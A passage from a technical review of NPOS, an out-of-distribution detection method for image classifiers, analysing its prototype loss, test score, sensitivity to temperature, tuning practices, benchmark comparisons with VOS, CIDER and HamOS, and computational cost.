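| CIFAR-10, from scratch | 94.21% | 93.86% | 0.62% | 0.27% |
| CIFAR-100, from scratch | 73.12% | 73.78% | 3.19% | 4.02% |
| ImageNet-100, from scratch | 84.16% | 84.23% | 7.17% | 7.52% |
| ImageNet-100, CLIP | 94.64% | 94.76% | 2.34% | 1.06% |
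| ImageNet-1K, CLIP | 79.64% | 79.42% | 3.42% | 2.66% |

Accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points in every case, with no consistent direction. Calibration improved with both CLIP models and on CIFAR-10, but got worse on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse with the ImageNet-100 model trained from scratch.

These changes may not be due to the outliers. The plain classifiers in the accuracy comparison used ordinary cross-entropy, and those trained from scratch had 100 epochs, while NPOS had 500. For calibration, it is unclear whether the comparison model used ordinary cross-entropy or R_closed. The runs with different starting epochs better isolate the outliers' effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 94.16% apparently without outliers and between 94.06% and 94.76% with them, so R_open did not visibly reduce it. Bitterwolf and colleagues found the same with real outliers. Sharing the encoder with a discriminator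 raised accuracy from 95.16% to 95.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.16% to 77.35% on CIFAR-100.

Tao and colleagues also tested networks trained from scratch on shifted data, images of the known classes that look different from the training images. The sets whose names end in C contain corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, and the others contain new photographs, drawings and other renditions. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation over five runs:

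| Shifted test set | Plain classifier | NPOS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.97 ± 0.36% | 72.63 ± 0.52% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 46.68 ± 0.24% | 46.93 ± 0.64% |
| ImageNet-C | 33.49 ± 0.34% | 34.29 ± 0.76% |
| ImageNet-R | 28.98 ± 0.62% | 29.50 ± 1.43% |
| ImageNet-A | 13.92 ± 1.46% | 12.16 ± 2.24% |
| ImageNet-v2 | 72.17 ± 0.95% | 71.67 ± 1.54% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 18.83 ± 0.24% | 17.94 ± 1.54% |

Average accuracy barely changed, apart from a drop of 1.8 points on ImageNet-A that is within the variation between runs. However, accuracy varied more between runs with NPOS than with the plain classifier on all seven sets, and its standard deviation on ImageNet-Sketch was six times as large. Perhaps the random outliers change the encoder somewhat differently in each run, which has little effect on familiar images but more on unusual ones.

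The most likely drawback of a conservative boundary is that the detector could reject shifted images that the classifier would have labeled correctly. For example, the embedding of a cat sketch may lie far from those of cat photographs, so a detector with a tight boundary could reject the sketch even if the classifier would have recognized the cat. Accuracy on shifted data doesn't measure this problem. Measuring it would require the share of shifted images that the detector rejects at its usual threshold, which Tao and colleagues do not report.

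## Compact class clusters and the score used at test time

R_closed, the classification part of the NPOS objective, uses class prototypes to shape the embeddings from which NPOS makes its outliers. The detector scores test inputs with the same prototypes.

### Pulling embeddings towards prototypes

Each class j has a prototype μ_j, a single vector that represents it. The network compares an embedding with every prototype by cosine similarity:

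f_j(x) = h(x) · μ_j / (|h(x)| · |μ_j|)

This is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. Tao and colleagues treat the K similarities as logits. Apart from one extra factor, R_closed is the cross-entropy of their softmax, averaged over ID examples with correct class y:

−log[ exp(f_y/τ) / (exp(f_1/τ) + … + exp(f_K/τ)) ]

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the class probabilities. With three classes and similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the first class gets a probability of 53% at τ = 1 and 99.9% at τ = 0.1. Once an embedding is clearly closest to its own prototype, the loss nearly vanishes at a low temperature but continues to pull the embedding toward that prototype at a high one.

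The printed loss divides each similarity by τ · |f| instead of τ, where the extra factor |f| is apparently the length of the vector (f_1, …, f_K). Taken literally, this weakens the pull, because similarities of 0.09, 0.01 and 0.01 give exactly the same loss as 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. An embedding with the first set of similarities is 85° from its own prototype, so the loss can be low even when an embedding is not close to any prototype.

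### Two sources of prototypes

When fine-tuning CLIP, Tao and colleagues use its text encoder to embed a prompt for each class label, and this embedding serves as the class prototype. The prototypes stay fixed while training moves the image embeddings towards them.

A network trained from scratch has no text embeddings. Recomputing each class mean over the whole training set after every step would be slow, so NPOS keeps a moving average instead. For each new embedding z of class c, scaled to length 1, it sets

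μ_c ← Normalize(γ · μ_c + (1 − γ) · z), with γ = 0.95

In two dimensions, let μ_c = (1, 0) and z = (0.6, 0.8), which are 53° apart. The weighted sum is (0.98, 0.04), and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.999, 0.041), so the prototype turns 2.3° towards the new embedding. If the update runs once per image, about 95% of a prototype's weight comes from the last 60 images of its class, which span little more than two batches on CIFAR-10. The prototypes therefore closely follow changes in the network's features.

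### The temperature experiment

Tao and colleagues set τ = 0.1 for training from scratch. For CLIP on ImageNet-100 they tried much larger values:

| τ | FPR95 | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13.83% | 94.80% |
| 6 | 10.32% | 94.64% |
| 7 | 6.26% | 94.58% |
| 8 | 5.76% | 94.76% |
| 9 | 9.99% | 93.58% |
| 10 | 8.92% | 93.30% |

FPR95 falls by 8 points between τ = 5 and τ = 8, ten times the standard deviation between runs, so NPOS is quite sensitive to τ. Accuracy on the known classes drops by more than a point at τ = 9 and τ = 10. The loss and the test score use the same τ, so the experiment does not separate its effect on training from its effect on scoring.

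These values are probably multipliers, although the printed formula divides by them. If the network divided its similarities by 8, no class out of 100 could get a probability much above 1%. But this network's calibration error was only 1.06%, so its average confidence must be close to its accuracy of about 95%. Multiplying by 8 is the same as dividing by 0.125, which is close to the value used for training from scratch.

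### What compact classes do for the sampler

NPOS ranks the members of a class by k-NN distance, and that ranking is easiest to interpret when the class forms one compact cluster. In CIFAR-10 experiments with NPOS, Li and Zhang measured an average angle of about 32° between test images and their class prototype, and about 90° between prototypes.

Suppose all embeddings have length 1 and deviate from their prototype in unrelated directions, as is typical in high dimensions. Two members of a class are then about 0.75 apart. A member 20° from the prototype is typically 0.64 from the others, and one at 45° is 0.89 from them. The k-NN distance therefore increases with the angle, so the boundary samples are the images least similar to their own prototype.

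Compact classes also leave empty space for outliers. With the same angles, typical members of two different classes are 1.41 apart, and a point halfway between the two prototypes on the sphere is 0.89 from both groups. Noise with a length of about 0.5 could reach such a gap. In 512 dimensions, this means a σ of about 0.02, but the published σ of 0.32 takes the outliers far past the gap. If NPOS instead adds noise with a σ of 0.32 to unnormalised embeddings of length 12, an embedding that starts 32° from its prototype typically ends up 43° from it, which is a much more useful place for an outlier.

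Detection got worse when Tao and colleagues replaced R_closed with ordinary cross-entropy. However, compact classes also help the detector directly, so this result does not show how much they help the sampler.

### CIDER: similar clusters without outliers

Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, shaped the embeddings in much the same way but used no outliers. Their method, CIDER, minimises

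L_dis + λ · L_comp

with λ = 2 by default. The compactness loss L_comp is R_closed without the factor |f|, and the prototypes follow the same kind of moving average. The dispersion loss L_dis pushes the prototypes apart:

L_dis = average over classes i of log[ average over other classes j of exp(μ_i · μ_j / τ) ]

At τ = 0.1, a pair of prototypes 50° apart contributes about 600 times as much to the inner average as a perpendicular pair, so the loss acts mainly on the closest pairs. Ming and colleagues argue that OOD embeddings tend to lie between the ID clusters. The embedding of a fox, for example, may lie between the cat and dog clusters, and is easier to tell from both if they are far apart.

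NPOS has no dispersion loss, but the denominator of R_closed pushes embeddings away from the prototypes of other classes, which spreads the classes to some extent. With CLIP's fixed text prototypes, a dispersion loss would have no effect.

On CIFAR-100, Ming and colleagues got an average AUROC of 85.67% with L_comp alone and 87.67% with both losses. Adding L_dis raised AUROC from 85.75% to 96.33% on LSUN but lowered it from 79.63% to 73.43% on Places365, although both are sets of scene photographs. With L_dis alone, detection was close to chance and the network classified only 2% of the known images correctly, because nothing tied the images to their prototypes.

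Ming and colleagues derive L_comp from the von Mises-Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Its density at z is proportional to exp(μ · z / τ). NPOS therefore trains its embeddings with a loss that favours a parametric shape, although its sampler assumes none. The loss doesn't require this shape, because it depends only on the probability of each class given the embedding. But the more closely the classes fit the shape, the less NPOS gains from a sampler that can handle classes of any shape.

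### The test score and the claim about a boundary

At test time, NPOS scores an input by its largest softmax probability over the prototypes:

S(x) = max_j exp(f_j/τ) / (exp(f_1/τ) + … + exp(f_K/τ))

The score comes from maximum concept matching, which detects OOD inputs with CLIP without fine-tuning it. Cosines never exceed 1, so a longer embedding cannot push S toward 100%, as it can with ordinary softmax confidence.

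Tao and colleagues write that NPOS "facilitates learning a reliable decision boundary" between ID and OOD data. The outlier network φ learns a boundary, but the detector does not use φ. The detector's boundary is where S(x) equals the threshold λ. The formula for S does not include the synthesised outliers, and the choice of λ depends only on the scores of ID data.

The detector's boundary is also much simpler than the one the sampler is meant to trace. S depends only on the K similarities, so two embeddings with the same similarities get the same score even if one lies among the training data and the other in an empty region. With ten classes and 512 dimensions, an embedding's component in the 502 directions orthogonal to the prototypes affects the score only through the component's length, because a longer component brings every cosine closer to zero. The outliers are better described as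 regularising the encoder, while the prototypes and the threshold define the boundary.

### Scoring by nearest-neighbour distance instead

The same network can also score a test input by its k-NN distance to the training embeddings, as CIDER does by default. This takes more memory because the detector stores the training embeddings (50,000 for CIFAR-10) instead of ten prototypes, but the score can reflect the actual shape of the data.

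The two scores can disagree even when every class is compact. The table assumes ten perpendicular prototypes, τ = 0.1 and training embeddings 32° from their prototype. Each test embedding is perpendicular to all the prototypes that the table does not mention:

| Test embedding | Softmax score S | Distance to typical members of the nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| ID, 32° from its prototype | 0.998 | 0.75 |
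| OOD, 59° from the nearest prototype | 0.95 | 1.06 |
| OOD, 70.5° from the nearest prototype | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| OOD, halfway between two prototypes | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The softmax score ranks the halfway point as the most likely of the four to be OOD, while the distance ranks it as the least likely of the three OOD embeddings. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2023) describes the same contrast in a toy experiment. Classifier-based scores were low in the narrow region between two classes, as they should be, but too high far outside the data. k-NN distance worked well far from the data but less well between the classes. Switching scores could therefore change how well NPOS detects near-OOD and far-OOD inputs.

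Later comparisons have not always used the original score. Li and Zhang use k-NN distance for their own method, HamOS, and in one experiment scored the other trained methods with both k-NN and Mahalanobis distances, so their main figures for NPOS are probably for k-NN distance. For OpenOOD, Zhang and colleagues trained NPOS without a final linear classifier, which rules out ordinary softmax confidence but leaves both prototype similarity and k-NN distance possible. Differences between these results and the original ones may come partly from using a different score.

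### How far OOD inputs lie from the prototypes

If the outliers help by changing the encoder, real OOD inputs should end up further from the prototypes. Li and Zhang measured this with CIFAR-10 as ID data and five OOD test sets, after fine-tuning a pre-trained network for 20 epochs with each method. They converted average cosines into angles:

| Method | Synthesised outliers | OOD input to nearest prototype | Between prototypes | ID input to own prototype |
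|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD+ | no | 20.6° | 53.7° | 15.9° |
| PALM | no | 53.1° | 93.7° | 40.9° |
| CIDER | no | 59.0° | 95.5° | 34.7° |
| NPOS | yes | 70.5° | 90.6° | 31.9° |
| HamOS | yes | 78.7° | 86.5° | 34.7° |

SSD+ and PALM are also contrastive methods, and PALM gives each class several prototypes. The 11.5° difference between NPOS and CIDER is about ten times the standard deviation between runs. OOD inputs are further from the prototypes than ID inputs are, by about 39° with NPOS and 24° with CIDER. The prototypes are closer together with NPOS than with CIDER, so the improvement does not come from spreading the classes. CIDER's prototypes are already almost as far apart as possible, since the average cosine between ten prototypes cannot correspond to more than 96.4°.

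A random direction in 128 dimensions would be about 82° from the nearest of ten perpendicular prototypes. With NPOS, photographs of house numbers averaged 85.7° from the nearest prototype, so they were no closer to the known classes than chance would produce. The average over all five test sets was 70.5°, which means that other OOD inputs are still closer to some class than a random direction would be.

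These angles fit the idea that training with outliers moves real OOD inputs away from the prototypes, but they do not prove it, because NPOS and CIDER also differ in their other losses and Li and Zhang did not measure a network trained with R_closed alone. HamOS is a closer comparison because it adds outliers to CIDER's losses, and its separation is nearly 20° larger than CIDER's. But HamOS also adds a cross-entropy loss, and its outlier loss acts directly on the prototype similarities, unlike the one in NPOS.

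Large gains in separation are also possible without outliers. Ming and colleagues measured how much further OOD inputs were from the nearest prototype than ID inputs, again with CIFAR-10 as ID data. The difference was 12.0° after ordinary cross-entropy training, 29.9° with SSD+ and 42.5° with CIDER. They trained for 500 epochs, and their CIDER figure is well above the 24° from Li and Zhang's experiment, so the angles also depend on the training and the test sets.

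A larger average angle does not guarantee better detection. In Li and Zhang's experiments, SSD+ had by far the smallest separation but an FPR95 of 18.5%, compared with 32.3% for PALM. On photographs of textures and scenes, NPOS had about 7° more separation than CIDER but nearly the same FPR95. FPR95 depends on the OOD inputs that look most like ID data, and these can stay close to a prototype even as the average angle grows.

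## Measured detection accuracy in the original paper and in later tests

In Tao and colleagues' 2023 experiments, NPOS had the best average result of the methods compared, both with a fine-tuned CLIP model and with networks trained from scratch. In later comparisons, it kept its advantage on some datasets but did worse than competing methods on others. NPOS has sometimes done worse than a plain classifier on OOD images that closely resemble the training data.

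### The CLIP experiments of 2023

The main experiment used ImageNet-100 as ID data, and a second one used ImageNet-1K. The OOD images came from iNaturalist (limited to 110 kinds of plant), SUN and Places (both mostly scenes), and Textures. Every fine-tuned method started from the same CLIP weights and trained the same number of layers.

| Method | ImageNet-100: FPR95 | ImageNet-100: AUROC | ImageNet-1K: FPR95 | ImageNet-1K: AUROC |
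|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 24.72% | 95.76% | 43.55% | 90.62% |
| Softmax confidence | 41.87% | 92.98% | 67.31% | 80.64% |
| Energy score | 19.27% | 94.99% | 47.67% | 88.90% |
| k-NN distance | 17.91% | 95.16% | 42.19% | 90.97% |
| VOS | 19.16% | 95.69% | 43.24% | 90.86% |
| VOS+ | 15.08% | 96.77% | 41.32% | 91.19% |
| NPOS | 5.76% | 98.74% | 37.93% | 91.22% |

The rows for softmax confidence, energy and k-NN distance all use the same network, fine-tuned with ordinary cross-entropy. Tao and colleagues built VOS+ by combining the Gaussian sampler of VOS with the losses of NPOS.

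The paper emphasises the drop from 41.87% to 5.76%, a gain of 36 points over softmax confidence. But ordinary fine-tuning had made CLIP a worse detector, so part of that gain only makes up for that loss. Compared with CLIP without fine-tuning, NPOS gains 19 points on ImageNet-100 and less than 6 on ImageNet-1K. Fine-tuning with NPOS also raised accuracy on the known classes by 5 points on ImageNet-100 and 11 on ImageNet-1K.

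On ImageNet-1K, NPOS has a lower FPR95 than VOS+, but their AUROCs differ by only 0.03 points. The average also hides a split between the test sets:

| OOD images | FPR95, CLIP without fine-tuning | FPR95, VOS+ | FPR95, NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.08% | 28.99% | 16.58% |
| Textures | 58.05% | 61.02% | 46.12% |
| SUN | 39.21% | 36.88% | 43.77% |
| Places | 44.88% | 38.39% | 45.27% |

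NPOS is much better on plants and textures, but on the two scene datasets it is about 7 points worse than VOS+ and no better than CLIP without fine-tuning.

The ImageNet-100 result also holds for other CLIP networks. With a convolutional network of similar size, FPR95 was 7.94% for NPOS and 59.02% for softmax confidence. With a larger transformer, the figures were 4.73% and 32.02%.

Over five repeated runs on ImageNet-100, FPR95 averaged 7.43 ± 0.8% for NPOS and 18.26 ± 1.1% for VOS. The typical gap is therefore 10.8 points instead of the 13.4 in the main table, but still far larger than the variation between runs. (The main table also seems to contain a copying error. VOS has identical figures for SUN and Places, and its four printed FPR95 values average 20.23%, not 19.16%. The repeated runs make the slip unimportant.)

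### How the settings were chosen

Tao and colleagues do not describe any separate OOD data for choosing settings. In their sweeps over queue length, number of candidates, temperature and starting epoch, the best result is always the 5.76% reported in the main experiment. This suggests they chose the settings based on results on the test sets. Du and colleagues, by contrast, used noisy validation images to choose some of the settings for VOS.

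Choosing settings by their test results makes the headline figure too optimistic, even if the settings make no difference. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best of 30 equally good runs would typically be about 1.6 points below their mean. The headline figure is 1.7 points below the five-run mean of 7.43%, so the mean is the better estimate of what a user of these settings would get. Even the mean may be optimistic for new kinds of OOD data, because the settings may suit these four test sets in particular.

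The choice matters because NPOS was no better than VOS when it had too few candidates. Tao and colleagues matched the number of outliers but do not say whether they otherwise tuned VOS or VOS+.

Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier detectors also had their settings chosen on test data. To prevent this, their OpenOOD benchmark sets aside OOD validation images. It uses 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images for CIFAR, from 20 classes that do not occur in the test sets, and 1,763 images from the OpenImage-O collection for ImageNet.

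### Separating the sampler from the loss

VOS and NPOS differ in their classification loss as well as in how they make outliers. Tao and colleagues tested both samplers with both losses on ImageNet-100, which gives a two-by-two comparison of FPR95:

| | Ordinary cross-entropy | Compact-cluster loss (R_closed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian sampler | 19.16% (VOS) | 15.08% (VOS+) |
| Non-parametric sampler | 17.94% | 5.76% (NPOS) |

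Changing only the sampler in VOS lowers FPR95 by 1.2 points, about the standard deviation between runs, and changing only the loss lowers it by 4.1 points. Changing both lowers it by 13.4 points, which is 8.1 points more than the sum of the separate reductions. Using five-run means for VOS and NPOS reduces this excess to 7.3 points.

The k-NN ranking works best on compact clusters. With ordinary cross-entropy, the non-parametric sampler had almost no advantage over fitted Gaussians, although it was originally developed to avoid the Gaussian assumption.

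The upper-left cell is not fully comparable with the others because VOS keeps its energy-based test score, while NPOS and apparently VOS+ use prototype similarity. The 4.1-point difference between VOS and VOS+ may come partly from the test score or from their different outlier losses.

The comparison between VOS+ and NPOS is better controlled, since Tao and colleagues state that the two differ only in how they synthesise outliers. NPOS lowers FPR95 by 9.3 points on ImageNet-100, but by only 3.4 on ImageNet-1K, where AUROC hardly changes. VOS+ has no repeated runs, so the smaller gain could be partly chance. The ImageNet-100 gain is too large for chance to explain, though better tuning of NPOS could have contributed to it.

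Tao and colleagues did not test plain noise in place of the boundary samples and the filter, which would be another useful comparison. Du and colleagues had already found that, in object detection, Gaussian noise unrelated to the data came within three AUROC points of VOS's structured outliers.

Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), in *GEM-FI*, ran a similar test on a CIFAR-10 classifier that estimates how much evidence supports each prediction. VOS outliers were an auxiliary part of its training. The OOD images were photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and the metric was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), where higher is better:

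| Classifier | AUPR without VOS outliers | AUPR with VOS outliers |
|---|---|---|
| DAEDL | 85.54 ± 1.40% | 87.34 ± 1.25% |
| Re-EDL | 89.89 ± 1.39% | 90.67 ± 1.10% |
| GEM-FI | 91.82 ± 0.32% | 92.59 ± 0.31% |

DAEDL and Re-EDL are earlier classifiers of the same type. All three improved with VOS outliers, but by less than two points, and for Re-EDL the gain is smaller than the standard deviation between runs. When Mohammed and colleagues replaced the VOS outliers in GEM-FI with simple noise in feature space, detection was worse than with VOS but still good. In this test, the structure of the outliers helped, but most of the detection accuracy came from the rest of the model. The result may not apply to NPOS, which they did not test, or to OOD images that are harder to detect than house numbers.

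### Networks trained from scratch

CLIP's pre-training data probably included many of the things that the OOD test sets show. Tao and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch, using only the ID images. Their average FPR95 figures were:

| ID data and network | Softmax confidence | Best method without outliers | VOS | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 57.67% | 28.41% (ViM) | 27.88% | 10.16% |
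| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 83.85% | 67.76% (ViM) | 68.18% | 40.77% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-101 | 79.05% | 50.09% (k-NN distance) | 56.99% | 31.13% |

The ViM score combines information from the embedding and the logits. NPOS has the lowest FPR95 in every row, by 18 to 27 points. It also has the highest AUROC, at 95.22%, 89.12% and 93.93%, compared with 94.10%, 78.95% and 88.65% for VOS.

On CIFAR-10, NPOS has an FPR95 17.7 points lower than that of VOS, but its AUROC is only 1.1 points higher. On Places365, another set of scene photographs, NPOS halves the FPR95 of VOS, from 37.95% to 18.57%, yet has a slightly lower AUROC (91.35% against 91.78%). This can happen when a detector accepts fewer OOD images but gives higher scores to those it accepts. From the printed figures, the Places365 images that NPOS accepts must outscore at least 25% of the ID images on average, while those that VOS accepts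 outscore at most 22%. NPOS might therefore offer much less benefit to a user who needs a stricter threshold than the usual one, which accepts 95% of ID images.

NPOS had its worst result on Places365 with CIFAR-100 as ID data, where its FPR95 was 80.41%, compared with 29.95% for VOS and 44.15% for the energy score. This gap may not be real, because *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly equal figures for the same pair of datasets, with 79.77% for VOS, 79.75% for NPOS and 79.81% for softmax confidence.

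In the 2023 table, the Places365 figures for some methods may be swapped with those for LSUN, a third collection of scenes. With CIFAR-10, the energy score did far better on LSUN than on Places365, but the table shows the opposite for CIFAR-100. If the two figures for VOS were swapped back, its FPR95 on Places365 would be 75.61%, only 5 points better than that of NPOS. A swap would not change the averages over all test sets.

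These experiments include neither VOS+ nor CIDER, so they show that the whole NPOS recipe worked well but not how much the outliers contributed. NPOS also trained for five times as many epochs as the networks behind the softmax, ViM and k-NN results.

Pre-training matters at least as much as the choice of detector. With the same ImageNet-100 classes and four OOD collections, CLIP without fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 24.72%, better than the 31.13% for NPOS trained from scratch.

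### Near-OOD and far-OOD images in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues tested about 40 methods with the same data and code in OpenOOD v1.5. Two of the twelve authors, Xuefeng Du and Yixuan Li, also co-wrote the NPOS paper, so the test is only partly independent. For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, they used ResNet-18 networks and averaged each result over three training runs.

Most OOD data in earlier papers, including the collections that Tao and colleagues used, would count as far-OOD by OpenOOD's standards. For ImageNet-200, OpenOOD adds two near-OOD sets. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO has 5,879 images that its makers selected by hand. The table gives AUROC:

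| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 88.03% | 80.27% | 83.34% | 90.13% |
| VOS | 87.70% | 80.93% | 82.51% | 91.00% |
| CIDER | 90.71% | 73.10% | 80.58% | 90.66% |
| NPOS | 89.78% | 78.35% | 79.40% | 94.49% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.82% | 88.30% | 84.84% | 89.02% |

On ImageNet-200, NPOS scores 4.4 points higher than softmax confidence on far-OOD images but 3.9 points lower on near-OOD images. No other method without real outliers did better on the far-OOD images in the main comparison. On near-OOD images, NPOS also does worse than softmax confidence for CIFAR-100, though slightly better for CIFAR-10. The standard deviation between NPOS runs is at most 0.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

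The drops in near-OOD detection probably come more from the compact clusters than from the outliers. CIDER trains without outliers, and it also falls below softmax confidence on near-OOD images for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. VOS trains with outliers but keeps ordinary cross-entropy, and it stays within a point of softmax confidence on all three datasets. A loss that pulls every dog image towards one prototype does little to make the network preserve differences between kinds of dog, so an unfamiliar animal that looks like a dog may also end up close to that prototype.

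On CIFAR-100, NPOS scores 5 points higher than CIDER on near-OOD images, so the outliers may have recovered some of the lost accuracy there. On ImageNet-200, the two methods differ by less than the standard deviation of CIDER's results.

Outlier exposure with real images shows the opposite pattern on ImageNet-200. Compared with softmax confidence, it improves near-OOD detection by 1.5 points but worsens far-OOD detection by 1.1 points. Its training outliers are photographs from the other 800 ImageNet-1K classes, and these photographs are similar in style to the near-OOD images.

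For CIFAR, the training outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes, and one of the two near-OOD test sets is Tiny ImageNet, which is also drawn from ImageNet but has different classes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high near-OOD score on CIFAR-100 to the similarity between the training outliers and this test set. Even so, the 10-point lead over NPOS shows that real outliers can be very useful when suitable ones are available.

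### Re-runs and comparisons from 2025

Li and Zhang re-ran NPOS, VOS and CIDER to compare them with their own method, HamOS. For each method, they took a network already trained to classify the in-distribution data and fine-tuned it for 20 epochs. The network was a ResNet-34 for CIFAR and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-1K.

| ID data | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Accuracy on known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
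| CIFAR-10 | VOS | 42.37 ± 21.13% | 91.42% | 95.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIDER | 16.28 ± 0.68% | 95.76% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | NPOS | 14.39 ± 0.87% | 96.61% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-100 | VOS | 58.55 ± 1.53% | 81.40% | 74.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIDER | 49.64 ± 1.80% | 81.77% | 75.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | NPOS | 51.41 ± 1.88% | 81.02% | 74.53% |
| ImageNet-1K | VOS | 45.96% | 87.92% | 76.25% |
| ImageNet-1K | CIDER | 46.31% | 84.88% | 73.12% |
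| ImageNet-1K | NPOS | 50.41% | 83.45% | 69.92% |

On CIFAR-10, NPOS is slightly better than CIDER, by about two standard deviations. On CIFAR-100 it is slightly worse, by about one standard deviation, so that difference could be due to chance. VOS varied so much between runs on CIFAR-10 that its average there means little.

OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K results contradict those from 2023. NPOS has a higher FPR95 than VOS and CIDER, and its accuracy is more than 6 points below that of VOS. In the 2023 tests, NPOS with CLIP classified ImageNet-1K images about as accurately as a plain classifier. The OpenOOD results do not establish how accurate NPOS is, because its official code included no way to measure accuracy without a final linear classifier.

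However, the pattern across the ImageNet-1K test sets is similar to the one in 2023. NPOS had a lower FPR95 than VOS on Textures (41.40% against 46.49%) but a higher one on SUN (61.84% against 48.11%) and Places (63.80% against 58.59%). NPOS therefore detects scenes poorly whether it starts from CLIP or from a ResNet.

Ye and colleagues also compared the three methods with one of their own, which uses background features from the training images as outliers. They do not say whether they re-ran the older methods or copied published results. Their average FPR95 figures are:

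| ID data and network | VOS | CIDER | NPOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 27.01% | 16.22% | 18.67% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | 80.53% | 50.66% | 45.84% |
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 57.85% | 48.03% | 36.13% |

The ImageNet-100 figures agree well with those of Tao and colleagues, who got 56.99% for VOS and 31.13% for NPOS with a larger network. On the CIFAR datasets, NPOS and CIDER rank in the opposite order to the one Li and Zhang found.

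### Why the comparisons disagree

The choice of test sets can explain the reversal on CIFAR-100. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, NPOS beats CIDER by more than 20 points on LSUN-R and iSUN, two of the six OOD sets. Without those two sets, the average FPR95 is 44.8% for NPOS and 40.7% for CIDER, so CIDER does better, as Li and Zhang also found.

Removing LSUN-R is reasonable because its images contain obvious artefacts, which a detector can pick up without recognising that the content is unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues excluded it from OpenOOD for this reason. The test sets do not explain the reversal on CIFAR-10, because removing LSUN-R and iSUN increases CIDER's lead there. Differences in training are a more likely cause.

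Some OOD sets also contain images of the known classes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR. For ImageNet, Tao and colleagues state that their OOD categories do not overlap with the ID classes, but a photograph labelled "harbour" can still show a boat from one of the ID classes.

Suppose a share s of the test images really show known classes, and the detector accepts 95% of those, as it should. If the true FPR95 is f, the measured value is

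(1 − s) · f + 0.95 · s

With s = 5%, a detector with a true FPR95 of 5% appears to have 9.5%, nearly twice as much, while one with a true FPR95 of 50% appears to have 52.3%. Contamination therefore raises the measured FPR95 of good detectors most and makes the differences between methods look smaller than they are.

With ImageNet-1K as the training set, NPOS did worst on SUN and Places. OpenOOD's ImageNet benchmarks include neither set, so those results do not lower its scores there. Contamination alone would not explain the losses, because VOS+ was tested on the same images in 2023 and did better.

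The starting network and the prototypes may explain much of the difference on ImageNet-1K. CLIP's text embeddings provided NPOS with ready-made prototypes. A ResNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy has none, and Li and Zhang trained it for 20 epochs to reorganise 1,000 classes around new ones. CIDER also lost accuracy in this experiment, which suggests that the reorganisation itself is difficult. The CLIP run on ImageNet-1K was also longer, lasting 60 epochs, with outliers used in the last 40.

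Tuning is another likely cause. For methods with their own training set-up, the OpenOOD team used the official code and settings where possible, but Tao and colleagues published no settings for ImageNet-200. Good values probably depend on the network and the size of its embeddings. For example, Li and Zhang's own method uses 128-dimensional embeddings for CIFAR. In that space, noise with the published variance of 0.1 has a typical length of 3.6, half its length in 512 dimensions.

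Researchers who compare methods usually include their own and tune it more carefully than the others. This applies to the 2023 results for VOS and the 2025 results for NPOS. The OpenOOD benchmark was not published to promote a new detector, so its results are the best available evidence on how NPOS compares with other methods, at least for networks of moderate size trained on CIFAR or ImageNet-200.

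### What NPOS costs to run

Tao and colleagues had eight GPUs and trained NPOS on ImageNet-100 almost as fast as VOS. Zhang and colleagues had two GPUs with 24 GB of memory each for their ImageNet models, and they left both NPOS and VOS out of their ImageNet-1K tests as "infeasible with our compute resources".

The number of classes explains part of this contrast, because each class needs its own queue. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 ResNet-50 embeddings per class, each with 2,048 dimensions, the queues alone take about 8 GB of memory.

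Computing distances could be a much bigger problem. With 300 boundary samples per class and 1,000 candidates around each, the method as written tests 300,000 candidates per class at every training step. Comparing each candidate with the 1,000 stored embeddings of its class takes 300 million distance calculations per class, or 300 billion for all of ImageNet-1K. With 2,048 dimensions, that is about 600 trillion multiplications. A GPU that does ten trillion multiplications a second would need about a minute per step, and one pass through ImageNet-1K at a batch size of 256 has about 5,000 steps.

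The program behind the 2023 results probably did much less computation than this. With CLIP's 512-dimensional embeddings and 100 classes, the same calculation gives about 15 trillion multiplications per step, which would be hard to fit into the extra 48 seconds that NPOS took to train compared with VOS.

Li and Zhang ran NPOS on ImageNet-1K using a single GPU with 32 GB of memory. They froze the first three stages of the ResNet-50 during fine-tuning. For HamOS, they also reduced the embeddings to 256 dimensions and stored only 100 per class, which shrank the queues from 8 GB to 0.1 GB. They report that HamOS took less time than NPOS on ImageNet-1K, even though HamOS has a more elaborate sampler.

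The amount of computation needed at test time depends on the score. Prototype similarity adds almost none beyond running the network, whereas a k-NN score has to search the stored training embeddings for every input. Zhang and colleagues timed the detectors on batches of 200 ImageNet images and found that some, including k-NN distance and CIDER, can take orders of magnitude longer than softmax confidence.

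## Other ways to place synthesised outliers

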